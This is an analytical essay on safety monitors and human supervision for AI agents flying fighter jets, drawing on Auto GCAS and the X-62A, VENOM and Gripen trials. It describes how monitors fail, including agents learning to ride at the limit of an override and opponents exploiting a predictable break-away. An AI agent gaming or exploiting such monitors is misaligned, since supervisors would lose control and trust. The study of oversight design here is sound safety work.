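Air forces have used run-time assurance for years to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

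Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system flies one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. According to Hobbs and colleagues, although it is a safety system, its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, describes not interfering as activating only when a ground collision would otherwise happen.

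The order reflects how pilots behave. One pilot told researchers that a single automatic climb, or "fly-up", when there was no danger would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers chose a criterion of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

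Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The count may be old, because the page describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a future event. In December 2026 Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli unit, gave the same figures as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on Israel's plan to install the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

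Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, though Lockheed is certain of only one. Even the lowest totals are impressive, given that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited by Lockheed. The US Navy will also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

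The record shows that a simple program can safely take over a fighter at the last moment, but some of the design doesn't carry over to agents. A pilot can interrupt Auto GCAS or switch it off, but an agent must not be able to do either. Auto GCAS also stops intervening if a supporting subsystem fails, which is sensible when a conscious pilot is flying. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same rule would leave the agent unsupervised just when its own data might be wrong. The ground is also fixed and mapped, while an enemy aircraft moves and may try to exploit the limit. The related system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine possible manoeuvres instead of one.

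### Where to put a limit

Engineers can build a limit into the agent's training reward, its set of available actions, or an external monitor.

| Where the limit is | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training penalises the agent for crossing the limit | A large enough gain outweighs the penalty, or the situation was rare in training |
| Available actions | Software removes or caps certain commands | A permitted command leads to a forbidden state, or the cap blocks an escape |
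| External monitor | Software predicts the result and overrides the agent | The model or sensor is wrong, limits conflict, or the monitor acts needlessly |

A penalty in the reward discourages an action but doesn't forbid it. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and flying closer than 500 feet raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, which adds 0.2 to the average score. If flying that close also adds a 1% chance of collision, the extra penalty for a collision must exceed 20 before the agent does better by staying away. With a penalty of 30, the agent would still do better by flying close whenever the added risk was below about 0.67%. Hobbs and colleagues note that such weights are hard to set and provide no guarantees once the agent is operating.

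Engineers can also forget a rule. Air combat simulations for DARPA's ACE programme at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. A limit in the reward is still useful because it teaches the agent to avoid danger, so the monitor seldom has to act.

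Capping commands is simple and works even if the agent's network produces nonsense. Singletary and colleagues limited g-force by capping the command at 4 g. The aircraft still exceeded the limit slightly because its response was more complicated than the model assumed. Many other limits can't be enforced by capping commands. For example, whether a stick position is dangerous depends on the aircraft's height, so enforcing a minimum height requires a program that takes the aircraft's state into account.

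A cap on g-force that protects the airframe or a passenger could also make a collision unavoidable, because it widens the tightest turn the aircraft can make. At 800 feet per second, the tightest level turn has a radius of about 2,900 feet at 7 g and 5,100 feet at 4 g.

An external monitor works with any agent and can enforce limits on height or distance, but different limits may require opposite actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geographical boundary at the same time. One existing design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to build. If the boundary protects a neutral country's airspace, someone has to decide in advance whether to cross it to save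 the aircraft.

The monitor also complicates the agent's training. If the agent trains without the monitor, an override may leave it in a situation it has never met. If it trains with the monitor, it may learn to fly right at the limit because the override prevents the consequences of crossing it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, how best to include run-time assurance in training is an open research question.

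### What engineers can write as a limit

An automatic limit needs a quantity the aircraft can measure or calculate, a threshold people can set beforehand, and an action that keeps the aircraft from crossing it. Limits for collision avoidance, structural load and geography meet all three conditions reasonably well. The aircraft can measure roughly where it is and how hard it is turning, and it can climb, ease off or turn back.

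Automatic limits are mostly unsuited to enforcing proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, because no sensor measures the advantage and the acceptable harm changes with the facts. Engineers can enforce narrower rules, such as no weapon release within 500 metres of a listed hospital, because the system can easily default to holding fire. That rule would protect the hospital if the list was correct. It would not protect families sheltering in an unlisted school, and an attack 501 metres from the hospital could comply with the rule and still be unlawful. Holding fire can also lead to deaths if friendly troops are under attack.

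Fit with a wider plan is also hard to capture in a fixed limit. An agent escorting a transport aircraft might chase a decoy while obeying its limits on height, g-force and area. Engineers could add a rule that it must stay within 20 kilometres of the transport, but the commander might want it to go further if the real threat were 25 kilometres away. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested designs in which separate monitors check the aircraft's stability, guidance commands, waypoints and assigned tasks. The higher monitors can detect a waypoint in a forbidden area, but they can't be used to judge whether the mission is wise.

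### Tight limits and useful tactics

A wide safety margin can rule out the tactics that make a learned agent worth having. The head-on gun attack that won the AlphaDogfight Trials depended on getting very close. Suppose two aircraft approach at 500 feet per second each, the opponent flies straight, and the agent's aircraft can turn away at 8 g without first having to roll. The agent must start turning at a range of about 2,000 feet to stay 500 feet from the opponent. By then, under the contest's gun model, it would have inflicted only 16% of the damage available in the pass. If the minimum distance were 100 feet, it could wait until about 900 feet and inflict 71%.

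A predictable override also helps an opponent. An enemy who learns that a drone always breaks away at a certain distance could drive it off by flying straight at it.

The usual reply is that commanders can set limits for each mission. An air force might set a minimum of 500 feet in training and 100 feet, or none, for a cheap uncrewed aircraft in combat. Auto GCAS already works somewhat like this. Pilots can choose a normal mode or a low-flying mode with smaller safety buffers. The smaller buffers give less protection but cause fewer unwanted interventions. Commanders could change an agent's limits in the same way without retraining it.

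This works well for limits that exist mainly to protect people in practice combat, but it makes testing harder. If an agent always trains against other aircraft under the 500-foot limit, its supervisors won't see what it does at 200 feet in a real aircraft until war, when the looser limit leaves the monitor less room to correct a mistake. They can learn some of this earlier from simulation and from flights against an uncrewed target that the air force is willing to lose.

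## What flight trials of AI pilots have tested

Most of the public evidence about learned agents in real fighters comes from one aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other types of aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes a "sandbox" in the aircraft's flight controls, where an agent can send commands as if it were still flying the simulated aircraft. In Singletary and colleagues' X-62A tests, those commands set how fast the aircraft should pitch and roll, and another module turned them into movements of the control surfaces.

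### The first agent flights

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that two programmes shared 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December. Agents from DARPA's ACE programme flew dogfights, while the laboratory's own agents fought one-on-one beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated. ACE also used simulated weapons and had a safety pilot aboard, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

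EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI supplied ACE's agents. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft first, but it went straight to a full-size fighter and says this saved a year or more. Lockheed Martin said in a release carried by ASDNews, *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023), that an agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours. That is nearly an hour and a half per flight if the total covers the same 12 flights.

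Engineers could swap one programme's agents for the other's in minutes, and could fly an agent, study the data, update the agent and fly it again within hours. An official at the laboratory credited the aircraft's "safety trip system" for this, a set of automatic limits that provide run-time assurance.

### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

Over about two weeks in September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive set-ups, in which the agent had to escape the F-16 behind it, probably because the human pilot could then control the distance between the aircraft. The team then moved to offensive set-ups and finally to "high-aspect" ones, in which the two aircraft flew nose to nose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that students at the Test Pilot School had a large part in designing the tests.

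Accounts differ on how many flights the campaign included. The magazine says that agents completed 21 missions without dogfights before the dogfights began. The Department of Defense's programme update, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), gives 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The Air Force's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), also gives a total of 21. The official figure therefore covers the campaign up to the month of the dogfights and most likely includes them. It overlaps with the laboratory's 12 flights, but some of those belonged to the other programme, so adding the two figures or subtracting one from the other would give a wrong count.

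Accounts of the speeds also differ. Kohler says that the aircraft got as close as 2,000 feet "at 1,200 miles per hour", while the magazine says the X-62A flew at Mach 2, which is at least 1,300 miles per hour. The official figure makes most sense as a closing speed, with each aircraft flying at about 600. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told The War Zone that dogfighting in general puts aircraft together at "1,200 miles an hour of closure". Turning radius also supports this reading. At 600 miles per hour, a 9 g level turn has a radius of about 2,700 feet. At 1,200, the radius would be four times as large, about two miles, and the aircraft could hardly have stayed close enough to fight.

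At that closing speed, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in 1.1 seconds. But 2,000 feet is still four times the usual training minimum, so the flights cannot have tested the close-range part of Heron's head-on attack, even though they included nose-to-nose fights.

### What the agents were given

The agents did not have to find their opponent, because the crewed F-16 sent its position and movement to the X-62A over a data link. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, told reporters that his team had fitted pods to both aircraft for this purpose, and that the data contained noise and so was "not as clean" as a simulator's. Real enemies don't broadcast their positions, and the X-62A had no sensors that could have tracked an opponent throughout a turning fight. A nose radar, for example, covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft.

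The weapons were also simulated. Johns Hopkins APL built the weapons models and the software that connected every team's agents to the aircraft and monitored compliance with the training rules. The Department of Defense says that the team also tested whether agents stayed within weapons engagement zones and kept clear lines of fire. Simulated weapons are enough to test this geometry, because the software only has to work out what lies along the line of fire. They can't test whether an agent recognises a target correctly, which no agent had to do in these fights because its opponent continuously identified itself.

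The team kept changing the agents during the trials. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the team retrained agents daily and reprogrammed them overnight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off.

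### The safety record and the missing score

The safety pilots could disengage the agent without relying on its software. Kohler says they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron told the magazine that the two pilots aboard on the earlier flights never had to take control. The Debrief quotes Valpiani as saying there were "no violations of the training rules" in the campaign.

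This is a good record for a first attempt, but it is weak evidence about any single agent, because the 21 flights tested a series of agents. Even if they had all tested one unchanged agent under similar conditions, a clean record would rule out only a violation rate above about 13% per flight, with 95% confidence. The record is better evidence for the whole arrangement, in which engineers screened agents in simulation, the safety trips limited them in the air and a pilot watched.

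Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published how often the safety software intervened. An AI pilot that never approached a limit and one that the software had to restrain ten times per flight could both finish without a violation, but a supervisor could trust only the first with looser limits in combat.

Officials also withheld who won the dogfights. Valpiani cited national security and would say only that the agents "performed well in general", according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron said that the AI consistently beat human pilots, but he was referring to simulations. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said after a DARPA briefing on pitting crewed fighters against uncrewed ones that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether he meant the flights.

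Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements, but he did not name the opponent. He was almost certainly describing simulated fights, because a rate that high takes at least 1,000 engagements to observe, and Fortune (2024) reported only about two dozen similar flights between the first dogfight and May 2024.

Kendall rode in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while an agent flew it. The flight showed that the Air Force trusted the safety arrangements, but it added no published data on how well agents fight.

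### Where flight differed from simulation

DARPA said after the first flights that the agents' behaviour showed "some differences" from the simulations but no major problems. Valpiani later spoke of "many deviations, many differences" even when an aircraft received near-perfect data about its opponent. Neither has published a list, so outsiders don't know what the agents did differently.

A smaller project shows such differences more clearly. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports flights of an interceptor whose controller had learned in simulation. The first attempts went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the problem was the controller or the perception system that located the target, so they took perception out of the test by using a virtual target. DARPA's data link served much the same purpose. Valpiani said that his team wanted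 to isolate variables before adding more.

The controller could then reach its target, but in three of the six engagements with a stationary virtual target, it flew through the target and then turned aggressively to get it back in view. This happened because engagements in training had stopped once the interceptor reached the target, whereas nothing stopped them in the air. The researchers had found in simulation that approaching from behind worked best, but in flight the direction of approach did not necessarily matter. The controller swung the rudder back and forth heavily in both simulation and flight.

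The odd turns arose because training had never covered what happens after success, not because of a wrong number in the simulator. A fighter agent could have the same gap, because the simulated dogfights that Lockheed Martin used for training ended when one aircraft ran out of health. No reward in training shaped what an agent would do in the ten seconds after a kill, with other aircraft nearby. Test teams can easily check for this gap by letting the agent keep flying past the point where its training fights ended.

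Some faults arise because the simulated aircraft lacks limits that a real one has, such as the limit on airframe loads missing from the early ACE simulations. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Fortune that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". The team then put its flight data back into the simulator, which should shrink the known differences but doesn't help with situations that nobody has flown.

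### Live sensors

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin removed one of the biggest aids that agents had in earlier tests. In a test series named HAVE HEAT, an agent flew the X-62A to intercept a real T-38 jet trainer, using live data from the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracks the heat of other aircraft. The agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to a Lockheed Martin release quoted in The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*.

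Live data are harder to use than simulated data because they can be noisy, ambiguous or incomplete. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that test teams usually simulate targets and sensor inputs to avoid these complications, as engineers do when testing one component at a time. An infrared sensor emits no signal that could warn the target, and radio jamming doesn't affect it, though cloud can.

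An intercept is a much simpler task than a dogfight. The agent has to manoeuvre the aircraft into position against a target, but it may not face an opponent trying to get behind it. Lockheed Martin has not said how many attempts, if any, failed, or whether the T-38's pilot tried to escape. The 27 intercepts show that an agent can fly an aircraft using data from a real sensor, but they don't give a success rate.

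A parallel series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the official account by Kohler, doesn't give the outcome of those tests. Lockheed Martin had also announced in February 2026 that one of its agents had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. Missile evasion suits an agent because there is little time to ask anyone for approval and little reason to require it.

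### VENOM and AIR

There is only one X-62A, and the Air Force wants to test agents on more aircraft, so it is converting six ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and an agent controlled one in July.

The conversion kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot in the cockpit flips a switch to give the agent control or take it back, which DARPA (2026) calls human-on-the-loop testing. DARPA has published no figures on how the agent performed.

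DARPA will use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is developing agents for combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights as now routine and longer-range combat as the next step. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who manages AIR, says in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the flights will progress from single aircraft to several at once.

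Longer range gives people more time. Two aircraft 46 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour have more than two minutes before they meet, so a pilot could approve a decision to attack or turn away. However, missiles shorten that time, and the agent's information about the enemy becomes less certain with distance. With several aircraft on each side, one person may also have to make several such decisions at once.

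According to Wertz (2026), the agents in *AIR* will start on crewed F-16s and then move to an uncrewed combat aircraft. That aircraft will have no safety pilot, and every American trial described here has relied on one. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme for DARPA, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI in the confusion of war.

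### The Gripen trials

Sweden's flights started with combat beyond visual range. Saab says Helsing's Centaur agent flew on the Gripen E three times, first on 28 May 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* gives the dates of the series as 28 May and 3 June. Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors almost a year before HAVE HEAT, though the companies have published less about how it did so.

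Centaur probably faced less live opposition than the announcements suggest. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D in the third. Saab counts all three as flights of the Gripen E, so the first two most likely had simulated opponents. If so, the public evidence of Centaur fighting a human pilot in the air comes from one flight. Helsing and Saab did not announce a score.

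In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had flown its own agents on the Gripen E, again beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents had accumulated millions of simulated flight hours and that Saab considers the capability "validated under real flight conditions". Saab did not disclose the number of flights, the opponents, the results or how a pilot could intervene. The announcement is good evidence that Saab can put an agent on a fighter, but it gives very little indication of how well the agent fights.

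Peter Nilsson, who heads the work at Saab, said that an hour's simulated exercise on a new Swedish supercomputer can generate as much data as a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of flying by a human pilot, according to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*. More simulation helps an agent practise rare situations, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator, such as a radar that works better than a real one.

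Nilsson also said that the harder question is how to turn successful flights into a reliable capability. Even so, Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Testing would be a natural next step, but operational use would need far more evidence than Saab has made public.

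Much less evidence is available about China. The War Zone wrote in 2024 that the Chinese military was reportedly pursuing aims close to those of ACE. Fortune reported the same year that there was no indication China could run such tests outside a simulator, in an article that relied on the people who operate the X-62A. Their view is informed but two years old, and the lack of Chinese announcements is weak evidence that China has flown no such tests. The operators also said that no other country had an AI jet like theirs, but Sweden flew one a year later.

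| Trial | What the agent controlled | What was simulated | Who could intervene, and how | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Manoeuvres at close and long range | Opponents, and the weapons in ACE's flights | Safety pilot could take control; automatic safety trips | 12 flights; "some differences" from simulation |
| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | Manoeuvres at close range | Weapons; the real opponent sent its position by data link | Safety pilot could disengage the agent; automatic safety trips | No training-rule violations and no use of the pilot's switch; no win rate |
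| Centaur on Gripen E, 2025 | Manoeuvres at long range, and cues to fire | Weapons, and probably the opponent in two flights | Safety pilot could take control | Three flights; no score |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Manoeuvres to intercept a target | Neither the target nor the sensor data | Safety pilot could take control | 27 intercepts in eight flights; no failure rate |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Flight of a converted standard F-16 | No details | Pilot could flip a switch | That an agent flew the aircraft; no performance figures |
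| Saab's agents on Gripen E, 2026 | Manoeuvres at long range | No details | No details | That the flights took place; no score |

### From the cockpit to a distant supervisor

A safety pilot is in an unusually good position to stop an agent, because the pilot feels the aircraft turn, sees the other aircraft, knows the test plan and can reach a switch that works without a radio link. The opponent is a colleague who follows the same training rules. Under these conditions, having a pilot aboard is a sensible way to test software that nobody fully understands.

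The X-62A dogfights give little evidence about whether a safety pilot could rescue the aircraft, because no pilot had to try. The pilots had a switch, but the flights did not show whether they would have noticed a dangerous manoeuvre in time to use it when the aircraft were about a second from meeting. Singletary's team handled the equivalent problem better by having its test pilot deliberately try to break the limits. Engineers could test safety pilots similarly by loading an agent with a hidden fault, flying it at high altitude against a virtual opponent and timing the pilot's reaction.

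A safety pilot's job also differs from that of a commander supervising the same agent from far away. The safety pilot mainly has to notice that the aircraft is about to hit something or break. The commander has to tell a good but unfamiliar tactic from a mistake, and may see only symbols on a screen. If two aircraft are closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they get 1,760 feet closer during a one-second delay in the commander's link. The published results of these trials include no test of a distant commander making such a judgement.

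War would add problems that the trials excluded or controlled. Agents in the 2023 dogfights relied on a radio link for their opponent's position, which jamming could have cut. HAVE HEAT shows one way to avoid that dependence, but its agent still had a single known target. An agent carrying live weapons in war might face several aircraft, some of them friendly or civilian, and would have to pick out the right one. The War Zone reports that the Air Force wants people to authorise lethal attacks for the foreseeable future, so an agent that lost its link would have to stop its attack unless someone had already approved it.

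The programme has answered such criticism by saying that it was testing whether agents could fly safely. Hefron said that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. Gray called dogfighting "the problem to solve" so that the school could begin testing autonomous systems in the air, and said the lessons would apply to every other task. Valpiani said his team chose dogfighting because it is dangerous but well understood. Instructors know what good flying and typical human errors look like, so they can recognise when an agent's errors are different.

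This is a fair answer to complaints about the data link and the simulated weapons. Starting with unreliable sensors and live missiles would have been reckless, and any failure would have been hard to trace. It is a weaker answer to complaints about the missing results, because an agent can obey every training rule by avoiding danger and never pressing an attack. Without a win rate or a count of safety trips, outsiders can't tell whether the agents were both safe and effective, or safe because they avoided fighting. DARPA could publish the number of safety trips without revealing much to an enemy about how its agents fight.

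The VENOM team could test remote supervision before AIR flights stop carrying safety pilots. A supervisor on the ground could have their own switch and only the information that an operational link would carry, while the pilot in the cockpit stayed ready to take over. The team could then delay the link, cut it without warning and compare when the two people chose to intervene.

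## What a supervisor can do during a fight

An agent's supervisor has to notice that something has changed, understand what the agent is doing, judge whether it is sound, decide on a response, give the order and confirm that the aircraft obeyed, all while the aircraft keep moving.

### How much time a fight allows

Two aircraft meeting head-on at 600 miles per hour each, about the speed of the X-62A dogfights, cover the last 2,000 feet between them in 1.1 seconds. Even if one turned away at 8 g the moment the gap reached 2,000 feet, and the other flew straight on, they would pass only about 160 feet apart. That is too late to keep to the usual training minimum of 500 feet, which requires starting the turn at about 3,500 feet.

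The supervisor's reaction time adds to that. If the supervisor needs one second to notice, two to understand, one to judge, and one to decide and press the switch, the two aircraft close 8,800 feet in those five seconds. The supervisor therefore has to start reacting when the aircraft are 2.3 miles apart, probably before the attack has begun to look unusual. A radio link with a delay of half a second each way raises the distance to 2.7 miles.

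A head-on pass gives a supervisor the least time to intervene. An aircraft chasing another from behind and gaining on it at 100 miles per hour takes nearly 14 seconds to close 2,000 feet, so a supervisor can tell the pursuer to break off. Beyond visual range, aircraft approaching each other from 46 miles apart have about two minutes before they meet. But a missile fired from that distance, averaging 2,000 miles per hour against an aircraft approaching at 600, takes only about 64 seconds to reach it, and the target's crew may not see the launch.

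| Situation | Time available | What a person can decide | What people have to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on pass, 2,000 feet apart | 1.1 seconds | Nothing that would take effect in time | Minimum distance and when to turn away |
| Chase from behind, 2,000 feet apart | 14 seconds | Whether to continue | How the agent moves the controls |
| Beyond visual range, 46 miles apart | One to two minutes | Whether to attack, which target, whether to withdraw | How to dodge a missile |
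| Planning cell | Minutes to hours | Which plan to use and what to change in it | The mission and the limits on every plan |

A planning staff has time for all six steps, though having many plans to review can use up that time. It also needs longer to confirm the effect of a changed order, because a brigade may take hours to show that it has understood the change.

A supervisor's most useful decision in a close fight is whether to let the agent start. Once two aircraft are turning around each other, the supervisor can do little except let the fight continue or call it off. Calling it off can be dangerous, because an aircraft that stops manoeuvring with an enemy behind it is an easy target.

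### A good surprise or a fault

When the agent does something nobody has seen before, the hard steps are understanding the action and judging it. If four in five of the agent's surprising actions are sound tactics and the rest are faults, a supervisor who stops every surprising action cancels four sound tactics for each fault caught.

Whether that is worth doing depends on the stakes. If letting a fault run costs L, cancelling a good tactic costs G, and p is the chance that the surprise is a fault, the supervisor should step in when

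p > G / (G + L)

If the fault does ten times as much harm as losing the tactic, as it might with a pilot aboard, the threshold is 9%, and the supervisor should stop every surprising manoeuvre. If it does twice as much harm, as it might with a cheap drone, the threshold is 33%, and the supervisor should let them all run. The supervisor doesn't need to look at the manoeuvre in either case, so their judgement adds nothing.

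A supervisor's judgement becomes useful when some sign helps distinguish faults from sound surprises. For example, a warning light might come on in 80% of faults and 20% of sound surprises. When it is lit, the chance of a fault rises from 20% to 50%, and when it stays dark the chance falls to about 6%. Under either set of assumptions about the harm each mistake would do, the supervisor should then stop surprising actions when the light is on and allow them when it is off. The sign must be something other than strangeness, such as two sensors that disagree about where the opponent is, or an aircraft that isn't following the path its own software predicted.

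### What might help the supervisor

The agent could show the supervisor what it is about to do, so that the supervisor can compare this with what it then does. This is hard because many learned policies produce only the next action and store no plan. Engineers can run the policy forward in a quick simulation, but the result depends on guessing the opponent's moves. With a layered agent, they can display the upper layer's current order, such as attack or escape, which changes less often than individual actions.

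*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a display of this kind that SoarTech, one of the teams in the AlphaDogfight Trials, built for a pilot whose aircraft an agent is flying. In a virtual-reality headset, one symbol showed the direction and strength of the turn coming in the next few seconds, and a voice warned of high g-forces. A second symbol showed the agent's assessment of its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Pilots found the second symbol useful, and some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The turn warning was not fully working when they tried it, so this evaluation doesn't show whether displaying the agent's intent helps.

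*Confidence reports.* SoarTech's display also showed the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reports that this number was difficult to compute and would probably have to combine the agent's own estimate with an outside one. An outside estimate would help because an agent that has misread the situation will calculate its chances from the same misreading. Engineers can check the number only by counting how often the agent wins within 30 seconds of the display showing it. They need about 290 fights in which the display showed 75% to confirm that figure to within five percentage points, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with real aircraft. The agent also revised its estimates several times a second, faster than a person can follow, so the designers had to smooth them.

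Experiments support confidence reports, though mostly outside air combat, and Taylor summarises two of them. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that people were better at judging when to rely on a decision aid if they saw its confidence change over time than if they knew only its overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue in 2020 that appeared only when a person's trust seemed wrong, and each worked better than no cue.

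*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) illustrates how a wrong confidence score can mislead people. The training company CAE, which employs Scielzo and Lin, paid for the experiment. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with almost no flying experience each sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed how likely each of five radar signals was to be a real target and not a decoy, and participants had instructions to treat any score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. In some missions the scores were wrong. Participants could check each aircraft's sensor readings, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

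Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.82 in missions where the scores were good or started out good, and 2.37 in the others. People also followed the advice more often and identified more targets correctly in the better missions. So they did adjust, but they received a prompt and truthful report after every choice, which combat seldom provides.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it. That would be a serious weakness in a supervisor, since an enemy could behave predictably until the agent had earned trust and then start deceiving it. They compared a mission that began badly and ended well with another that did the reverse. The paper gives two versions of the second mission, one with two good scores out of five and one with three. If it was two, both missions had the same number of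 good scores, and their order is a likely explanation for the difference in trust. If it was three, better advice may explain part of the difference. Only the first mission had hostile boats to avoid, which could also have affected trust.

Explanations from the system are of little use in a close fight because they take too long to read. A person reading at 240 words a minute needs five seconds for a 20-word sentence, and in that time the aircraft in the head-on pass close 8,800 feet. Explanations could still help someone deciding whether to approve a long-range attack. Wood (2026) writes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that an explanation may help an experienced operator predict the system, or it may give false security and dull the operator's own sense that something is wrong. He says that only research on real teams, with and without explanations, can settle which effect is stronger.

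*Conditions for breaking off.* Before the fight, the commander and the engineers could agree on when the agent will break off, for example if its estimated chance of winning drops below 40%, its fuel reaches a set level or its sensors disagree. The supervisor then knows what should make the agent leave and can treat a failure to do so as a clear sign of a fault. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system shows that this works for a simple condition such as approaching the ground. An estimated chance of winning is noisier. Requiring the estimate to stay low for three seconds prevents the agent from breaking off at every brief dip, but in a head-on pass the aircraft get a mile closer in that time.

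Some researchers would adjust the agent's freedom continuously instead. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a planning team in which the software's authority U changes at the rate

U̇ = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

where T is how well calibrated the person's trust is, S is how far person and software share the same picture, and σ is uncertainty about the surroundings. They intend authority to fall whenever uncertainty jumps. With their starting values of 0.4 for T and 0.25 for S, however, σ would have to exceed 1.07 before authority fell at all, and they set it at 0.35. In the simulation, trust then collapsed faster than the controls could reduce the software's authority, which ended in an abrupt withdrawal. No people took part and the coefficients are assumptions, so the model is no evidence that adjustable authority helps a human team.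 It does show that a rule can look cautious and react late.

### Measuring a pilot's trust in the air

Trust is well calibrated when a person relies on the agent as much as its performance warrants. Taylor gives a test, taken from Okamura and Yamada, that compares the agent's real probability of success, the probability the pilot believes it has, and the pilot's own probability when flying by hand. A pilot who would win 60% of the time over-trusts an agent that wins 50% if the pilot believes it wins 70%, and will wrongly leave it in control. Under-trust means taking over from an agent that would have done better. If the agent wins 75% of the time and the same pilot believes it wins 90%, the pilot overestimates it but is still right to leave it flying.

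DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme tried to measure pilots' trust in an AI agent from what they did and how their bodies reacted. The aim was to find out whether a pilot would leave the dogfight to the agent and concentrate on managing the wider battle. According to DARPA, test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers belonging to the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses.

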